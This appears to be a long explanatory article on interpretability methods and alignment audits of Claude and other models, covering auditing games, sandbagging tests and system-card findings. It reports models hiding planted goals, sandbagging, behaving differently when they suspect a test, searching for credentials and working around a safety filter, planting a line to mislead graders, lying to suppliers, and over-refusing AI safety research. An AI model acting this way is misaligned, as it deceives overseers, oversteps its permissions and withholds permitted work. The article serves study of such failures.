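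To test reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5. They took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the spider direction was not simply representing the number 8.

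The researchers then asked whether these directions matter more than the rest of an activation. They found representations of concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a J-space part, which is a sum of a few J-lens directions, and a remainder.

| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the representation's variance | New concept among the top five answers (report) | Answer changed as intended (reasoning) |
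|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions alone | not applicable | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 6–7% (report), 10–15% (reasoning) | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | the rest | 5% | 28% |

When the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space part in later layers, most of the remainder's effect on reasoning disappeared. This is the paper's best evidence, because a small share of the representation accounted for most of the effect on reasoning.

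Other abilities hardly depended on the J-space. When Claude was working with a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, so a word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does next. The lens showed no numbers when Claude was only breaking lines at the right width, but they appeared when the researchers asked for the length of a line.

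This matters for safety because a well-practised bad habit might also bypass the J-space. The lens did reveal one planted flaw, in a model with the hidden goal of pleasing reward models. Even when a user asked for 17 times 23, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", while the logit lens showed neither. But training had made that goal part of how the model represented itself, and a narrower habit might not show up in the lens.

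The researchers also tried to change what appears in the J-space. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to faking a software bug, even though nobody interrupted it. When they removed directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22, so the training had worked largely through those directions. The method looks promising, but training a model to represent ethical words makes finding those words in the lens weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

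Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who work on the neuronal version of the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research but also examined where Claude differs from people. The brain, for example, sustains a thought through loops between its regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens has found something significant, whether or not it resembles a workspace, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. For safety work, the lens's reliability matters more than the comparison with the brain.

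The J-lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and sometimes make no sense in later ones. In an informal replication on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. However, the replication used at most 150 texts to compute the average, and it is unclear whether such small models have a comparable workspace.

In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version of the original lens from its Fellows Program. The original averages Jacobians across positions, and some of those Jacobians are very noisy. The new method groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The method also calculates the Jacobians more cleanly and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it showed the middle steps of a model's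 reasoning more reliably than the original. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

### What attribution graphs can still do

| | Attribution graph | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Features and connections behind one token | A few paragraphs about one activation | A ranked list of single tokens |
| Preparation | Train a transcoder | Train two language models | Average Jacobians over 1,000 prompts |
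| Cost of each use | Often an hour or more of a researcher's time | About 500 tokens of text | One matrix multiplication per layer |
| Main weakness | Error terms and missing attention | Plausible but false claims | No phrases or relations between words |

The newer methods produce output that is easier to read. An NLA's output can spell out a suspicion such as "the user is really Russian", even if nobody thought to ask about it. A dictionary might have no feature for that suspicion, and the J-lens might give only "Russian". But NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, while the J-lens is light enough to scan many transcripts for cases that deserve a closer look.

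Unlike circuit tracing, the J-lens and NLAs do not show how the model reached its answer. A J-lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are connected, and an NLA text does not show which part of the activation led to which sentence. The verbaliser might also have worked out something that the original model had not. Researchers can, however, combine these methods with circuit tracing. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 although a rigged calculator had returned 492, NLA texts suggested that it was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier, and an attribution graph supported this.

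Reading activations also doesn't seem to help much in predicting what would have changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from language models and edited the prompts to find what caused it. AI agents with activation-reading tools, including NLAs, predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. A developer who can rerun the model should therefore test a suspected cause by changing the prompt, and use these tools mainly to decide which causes to test.

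## How often do auditors with these tools find a planted problem?

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model through training, and auditors search for it. The share of searches that succeed is the closest thing interpretability has to a measured detection rate.

Olah's group at OpenAI had played such auditing games with image networks. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported one with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

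### Four teams and one hidden goal

The model was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose goal was to please reward models. Lindsey and colleagues also studied this version with attribution graphs. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the first stage of its training used invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

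Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The first three teams found the goal, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

Three successes in three attempts don't establish a high success rate, because teams with only a 37% chance each would all succeed about one time in 20. The three teams also examined the same model, so their results show how reliably people find this flaw, not what share of flaws they would find. And because all three had both the weights and the data, their success rate can't separate the contribution of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from that of searching the data.

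Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. Even the autoencoder in the original audit had learned its features partly from the invented documents. Smith and colleagues were cutting back Google DeepMind's research on autoencoders that same month, but they cited that audit as a reason to keep using them to explore mysterious failures.

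The teams could also get hints without looking inside the model. Marks told VentureBeat that when researchers made the model write the user's next message, the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a third-person text about the assistant.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both tricks almost always failed on their version. An autoencoder that wasn't trained on the invented documents contained one feature that fired when the model acted on its biases, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending films. But the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama, and the researchers were unsure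 whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the answer.

### Auditors that can start again

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start from scratch each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs. It tended to get stuck on an early idea, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

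Boyer (2025) reports in reading-group notes on the study that the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report has a 13% chance of containing the answer, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the ten does. The combining agent therefore probably failed to recognise the right answer in many of the cases where one of its reports contained it.

According to Boyer, the investigator seemed to need either interpretability tools or a search of the training data, and with the best set of tools it found the goal in 44% of runs. It did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on data from every stage of training, which may explain much of the gap between 44% and 13%. Anthropic also said that interpretability and data search were key to winning.

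That is evidence for interpretability, but the result depends on how the researchers trained the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the data that had produced the flaw, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating text. A developer has its own model's training data, but a real flaw might come from a handful of documents or from no particular document.

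Another of Anthropic's agents, which only held conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. People then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The test was also easier, because the researchers had written the behaviours into the model's instructions instead of training them in, and the agent sometimes got the answer from those instructions.

### The same goal without the training data

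In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited the hidden goal using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. They trained both an NLA and an ordinary autoencoder on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models.

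In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with no training data to search found the planted problem 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then read NLA texts that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The ordinary autoencoder had features for single habits but not for the motive behind them, and it did not reliably help.

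An NLA raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data, but added nothing when the auditor could search only the first-stage data, where searching worked well on its own. Auditors did better with only the first-stage data than with all of it. They expected a flaw to come from later training, so when they had the later data, they mostly searched there and missed the invented documents.

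Succeeding without the data is an advance, because it is closer to what an auditor would face if nobody could trace a flaw to its source. But the researchers had help that such an auditor would lack, since they read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the goal. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. The change was reasonable, and they checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but it probably favoured the NLA.

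The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so it contained some information from the invented documents from the beginning. An auditor of a real model could also start with a copy of that model. Even with these advantages, the auditor missed the goal in at least 85% of the runs, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits it found. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model" of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

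### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The hidden-goal results all concern a single flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, either with examples of discreet answers alone or by penalising confessions as well. Combining the two planting methods with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

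The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
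| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None (conversation only) | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools succeeded because the helper model wrote and ran a varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone.

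None of the five tools for examining a model's internals (two kinds of steering, an autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles) did as well as the best conversational tools. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and then on discreet answers, the win rate averaged 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with conversation alone. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. When training had penalised confessions, they lowered the win rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

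They did help in some cases. For one version of a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. An autoencoder raised the count to 8, because features for regulation and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the tools that used a helper model raised it to 15.

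Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors often failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering hurt the audits because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed those false leads.

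This is the broadest comparison so far of these tools in audits, and it neither supports nor rules out the idea that examining a model's internals generally works better than questioning it well. The researchers said that more work on presenting the tools' output would probably improve the results, and that more capable agents may make better use of that output. They did not test NLAs, attribution graphs or comparisons of neurons before and after training.

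### Audits that include harmless models

A win rate does not measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Every model in AuditBench had one, the auditor knew this, and a winning run could include nine wrong guesses. To measure false alarms, researchers have to include models without a planted behaviour and not tell the auditors which ones they are.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, some with harmless quirks that might look suspicious. The other team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging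 all three benign ones.

The auditors were also allowed to train the models during another 80 person-hours of work. They then caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model benign.

The probes did better than this result suggests. They correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks. But the quirks also caused false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust. The UK's AI Security Institute, where many of the researchers worked, concluded that probes and autoencoders were useful but could be "fragile and easily confused".

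An audit without interpretability tools produced a much better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher given two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

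The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing, and some wrote that they intended to sabotage. Both experiments are also very small. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from their models, and false alarm rates cannot be estimated either.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. In many of these games, the researchers had also trained the model on documents that explicitly described the flaw. An auditor who knows there is a flaw will also keep looking for it, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model has to decide when to stop.

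They may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged as part of a plan might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. Most of the models with planted problems were also trained to hide them, while a model with an accidental flaw might not be. An auditor who finds a genuine fault that nobody planted gets no credit for it, so a low win rate can understate what the audit found.

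The researchers' main reply is that they need artificial flaws because they can't measure whether an audit succeeded without knowing the right answer. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that such flaws might not be representative. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues argued that the hidden goal is fairly realistic, since real models exploit biases in reward models, for example by flattering users. To address this objection, AuditBench varies how the flaws are trained into models, because nobody knows which method best imitates the flaws of future models.

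Testing on varied models makes the comparison between tools fairer, but it also shows that results carry over poorly. Tools that look inside the model went from helpful to harmful when the researchers changed how they trained in and concealed the same 14 behaviours, so there is little reason to expect any tool's success rate to hold for a flaw that nobody planted.

This affects how much a developer can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Marks suggested to VentureBeat that it would provide some assurance if the best auditors searched a model for hidden goals and found none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and the auditors never raise false alarms. With the best tool in AuditBench, auditors succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.5%. On the hardest group, the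 average success rate across all set-ups was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. The developer would not know which group its own model resembled.

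## What has interpretability shown about Claude models in practice?

Anthropic also uses these tools on models it is about to release, and reports the results in system cards, the documents published with new models that describe how the company tested them. Nobody has planted a flaw in these models, so the cards can't give a detection rate, but they show whether interpretability found a problem first or only explained one that somebody had already noticed.

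### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what is, as far as Anthropic knows, the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The audit focused mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. People had noticed the problem before anyone looked inside the model. In scenarios run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted 16.6% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, compared with 3.5% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

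Models rarely misbehave after saying they suspect they are being tested, so such remarks from Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on its excellent test results. It might behave worse in situations it believed were real. Ignoring the transcripts that contained these remarks would have helped Anthropic only if the model always said when it suspected a test.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early post-training version of the model with the final one. On one set of honeypots, the feature that had grown most in activation represented fake or suspicious content. They measured activation on the prompts alone, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about a test. Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models when the institute asked it directly whether a situation was a test. Anthropic therefore suspected that the model could already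 recognise tests early in post-training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent.

To test whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it. They chose ten dictionary features, such as one for living in a simulation or dream, and four differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They steered against each of these 14 directions at every token, as strongly as they could without making the answers incoherent.

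| Test | Spoken suspicion, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one honeypot test, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance check. It normally refused, but when researchers suppressed one direction in its activations, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal, even though the model didn't mention a test when it refused. But the steered model also deleted the files without writing any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such misconduct, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might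 have impaired its reasoning.

Suppressing ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones led to no misaligned actions, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation. This control is weaker evidence for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers did not match their strengths to the control's. Most directions had little or no effect, so the highest of the 14 results overstates the typical one. Without steering, the features only weakly predicted which answers from an earlier version of the model would be misaligned.

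In the experiment, the model misbehaved in up to 9% of the honeypots when it was less inclined to see them as fake, so its original score of zero made it look better behaved than it was. But evaluation awareness could not explain the whole improvement over Sonnet 4, which misbehaved more than 9% of the time. Neither the zero nor the 9% is an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, since the scenarios were contrived.

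In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made Sonnet 4.5 go along with harmful instructions rather than pursue aims of its own. In one conversation, it trained a system on personal data marked "do not use" while writing that this broke the rules. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its examiners, and suggested that recognising a test may just remind it of its principles.

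Interpretability had therefore confirmed an already visible problem and given a rough idea of its size. Anthropic released the model, concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic, and recommended that audits of this kind become standard in safety testing before release.

### Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less but recognised them better

By early 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's card for it includes these results from the AI Security Institute:

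| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A developer who counted only the model's spontaneous remarks would have thought the problem was disappearing. The institute found the gap by questioning the model, without access to its activations. Another outside tester, the nonprofit Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment because the model voiced so much suspicion during Apollo's tests.

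Anthropic's researchers used an early natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the card calls an activation oracle, to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, they sampled 50 tokens from each answer and turned the activations into text. They counted the model as suspicious if any of the 50 texts mentioned a test. A very high share of answers counted as suspicious, including many that did not mention being tested.

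Suppressing evaluation awareness almost eliminated spoken suspicion of being tested, but unspoken suspicion remained fairly common, though it also fell. A steered model that behaves well may therefore still suspect a test, so no suppression experiment, including the one on Sonnet 4.5, can establish how a model would behave if it were fully convinced that the situation was real.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later checked whether such readings are reliable. On 10 of 16 tests, they found signs of suspicion about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. They found the same signs in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing tests. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

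These rates are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested. If each text had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, checking 50 texts per answer would flag about 5% of answers in which the model suspected nothing. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model openly stated, because the sample often skipped the sentence stating that suspicion, and the texts for tokens right beside that sentence did not mention a test.

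The model also seemed to recognise published research. A well-known experiment from December 2024 gave Claude instructions from a fictional company, Jones Foods, to play down animal welfare. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the same format but without those instructions, it answered normally, but the texts from its activations mentioned Jones Foods and often December 2024. A published test may therefore be a poor guide to a later model, even if the model's answer doesn't show that it recognises the test.

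Suppressing evaluation awareness had less effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour than these readings might suggest. Only one of the four directions used to suppress it clearly increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime all stayed close to zero. Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this about requests from real users.

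The researchers also used suppression to check whether the model was sandbagging, or hiding its knowledge. Suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal did not change its accuracy on two sets of practical biology questions, so they found no evidence of sandbagging.

### Causes that the answers did not reveal

Interpretability was more decisive when researchers already had a strange behaviour to explain. Anthropic's automated auditor had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a software tool's output, as it did with the rigged calculator. Features for deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model was lying.

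The attribution graph suggested otherwise, since the model was reporting an answer it had already worked out. The deception features became active only after it had written that answer, 491. Text generated from its activations then described a deceptive response, and when the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model apparently did not plan to mislead anyone, but then detected the discrepancy and did not mention it.

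That diagnosis matters because a developer would treat a planned lie differently from an unreported slip. The evidence for it is good because three methods agree, but it comes from one worked example, and the dictionary could have missed an earlier sign of deception.

The most useful result came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka in the middle of the night, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA texts and a dictionary feature for Russia both pointed to Russian several words before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, so the word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch. In four other transcripts, the texts also mentioned the eventual language (Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish) long before the model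 used it.

The model seemed preoccupied with working out each user's real native language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but not the answers. They searched for such data and found it. People had already noticed the behaviour, but the researchers used interpretability to explain it and work out what to look for in a vast amount of data. Training a version without the faulty examples would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

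### What outsiders noticed first

Other problems with these models were discovered without examining their activations. For example, the AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's staff had not reported this as an obstacle, but the company reproduced the refusals and worked to reduce them. The refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14% for Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's test, and from about 60% to 26% on the institute's.

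Interpretability had a supporting role. Opus 4.6 refused to help make tests more realistic, giving the odd reason that this would undermine safety testing, and the researchers worried that it was hiding its real reason. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model was reading the prompt, and no new features for concealment appeared when it gave its reason. The model had apparently misjudged the request in good faith. Training did change in this case, but because an outside tester had complained.

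Andon Labs found more worrying behaviour when it tested how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending machine business. The model agreed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and told a customer it would refund her $3.50, then considered keeping the money because "every dollar counts". The test wasn't designed to measure honesty, and its instructions told the model to do what it takes to maximise profits. Anthropic responded by warning developers to be careful with such wording. Neither the behavioural audit nor the interpretability work had found this behaviour beforehand.

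### Watching Mythos Preview during training

For Opus 4.6, the researchers had begun to monitor features during training. Features for being tested fired for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 transcripts and revealed which kinds of training task made the model suspicious. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes monitoring on a much larger scale:

1. The researchers choose dictionary features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored).
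2. They regularly sample transcripts from training and record the highest activation of each feature.
3. They flag a transcript if that activation is in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
4. Claude groups the flagged transcripts and removes uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deception. People then read the most worrying groups.

This process did find problems. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked a tool for this because of a bug in the training task, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, but rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

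Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems that this monitoring revealed, making this the clearest example in these cards of interpretability being used both to find problems and to change a model's training. The company did not reward or penalise the model for its feature activations, so it avoided the kind of training that Amodei had warned could make the tools less trustworthy. However, reviewers never see a problem that activates none of the chosen features, so the monitoring can't show how much it missed.

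In one task, the instructions forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in a program. Mythos Preview used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. NLA texts described the line as a trick to mislead whoever scored the task, though the model had written nothing about this motive. A reader of the transcript could easily have missed it, because the line might look like a careless mistake.

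### Did the model know it was doing wrong?

Some early versions of Mythos Preview were reckless in pursuing what users wanted. In a coding session inside Anthropic, the model lacked the credentials to sign a change and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. As it did this, features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active. Anthropic concluded that the model registered the danger, but that it was unclear whether the model knew its actions were wrong.

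In a second session, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed with the filter, then immediately wrote a workaround that left the user to add the setting later. The filter caught this too. Features for evasion and secrecy fired during the episode, yet the NLA texts described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, not that it believed doing so was wrong. That is plausible, but it shows how much an investigator's conclusion can depend on which tool they use.

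Steering experiments made it even harder to interpret such features as warnings. Suppressing the feature for unsafe code stopped the model from searching for credentials, because it kept to ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model identified the danger and refused. Removing "bad" features to make a model safer could therefore also remove part of what makes it refuse unsafe actions.

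The researchers collected real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and restarted them just before that point. Unexpectedly, steering towards calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect. Even without steering, destructive actions tended to follow higher activity in the positive emotions.

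The final version of Mythos Preview behaved this way much less. Anthropic traced some of the aggressive behaviour to training data that had specifically rewarded it. It could not link the broader changes during training to particular internal mechanisms, partly because the effect of a feature often changed as training went on.

Suspicion of tests remained a problem with Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on the model, reports that it privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Among individual turns, the summary reports unspoken suspicion alone in 6.5% and spoken suspicion alone in 0.8%. Suppressing evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. Anthropic nevertheless considered the 29% rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a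 reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

### Incidents that raised the risk estimate

The next model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for its users. Anthropic's card reports that, according to its interpretability analyses, Mythos 5 is aware that these actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This is a firmer claim than Anthropic made about the hunt for credentials, but it concerns the model's state of mind during behaviour that was already known.

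Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, sometimes without saying so. In behavioural tests, it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview but better than models from other developers.

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity tests, a reason it also discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Years of research on reading models' activations had not led Anthropic to raise the estimate earlier.

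Anthropic released the models anyway, and released their successors on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the alignment risk section of their system card as an update to the previous assessment, so the new assessment presumably still rests partly on evidence about earlier models.

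### Part of every assessment, but no longer under a dated goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. One goal was to uphold Claude's constitution, partly through systematic audits of Anthropic's models. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part of our overall alignment assessment methodology" and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. In the same entry, it retired the goal in its current form while considering which goals would do most for alignment.

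The entry gives mixed results for the rest of the goal. Anthropic had kept the constitution public and up to date. It had tested its arguments about alignment on models with planted problems, but less extensively than planned. It had also checked samples of its training data against the constitution, but stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

Although Anthropic retired the goal, its roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures it expects to have in place by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The company's security and safeguards goals have target dates, but its only alignment commitment now is a minimum one, to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Even the favourable part of the entry measures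 how widely Anthropic uses interpretability, not how many problems are found this way.

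## Why did interpretability teams turn to nearer goals?

On 3 December 2026, about six weeks after retiring its roadmap goal, Anthropic explained why it was moving interpretability research away from full reverse engineering and towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Lindsey writes that the team has also adopted new ways to describe model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

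Lindsey begins with the needs of current safety work. Anthropic wants interpretability to explain misaligned behaviour, detect it during training and use, and predict how training will affect the alignment of future models. Two developments have made these needs more urgent.

One reason is that models' written reasoning may now reveal less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, people who read only transcripts will miss more, and tools that read activations will be more useful.

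The other reason is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what drove its decision, and then explain this to the public.

Some basic research continues. The team's stated directions are monitoring misalignment that a model does not state, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying the basic science of model cognition and generalisation (how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations). Unlike the old programme, research on generalisation does not require a complete list of a model's parts.

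### What Google DeepMind gave up

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, abandoned complete reverse engineering as their goal. They listed the objection that they were just giving up, and replied that in a strictly technical sense they were. They still felt good about their actual aim of making the arrival of AGI go well, because they no longer thought it required near-complete understanding.

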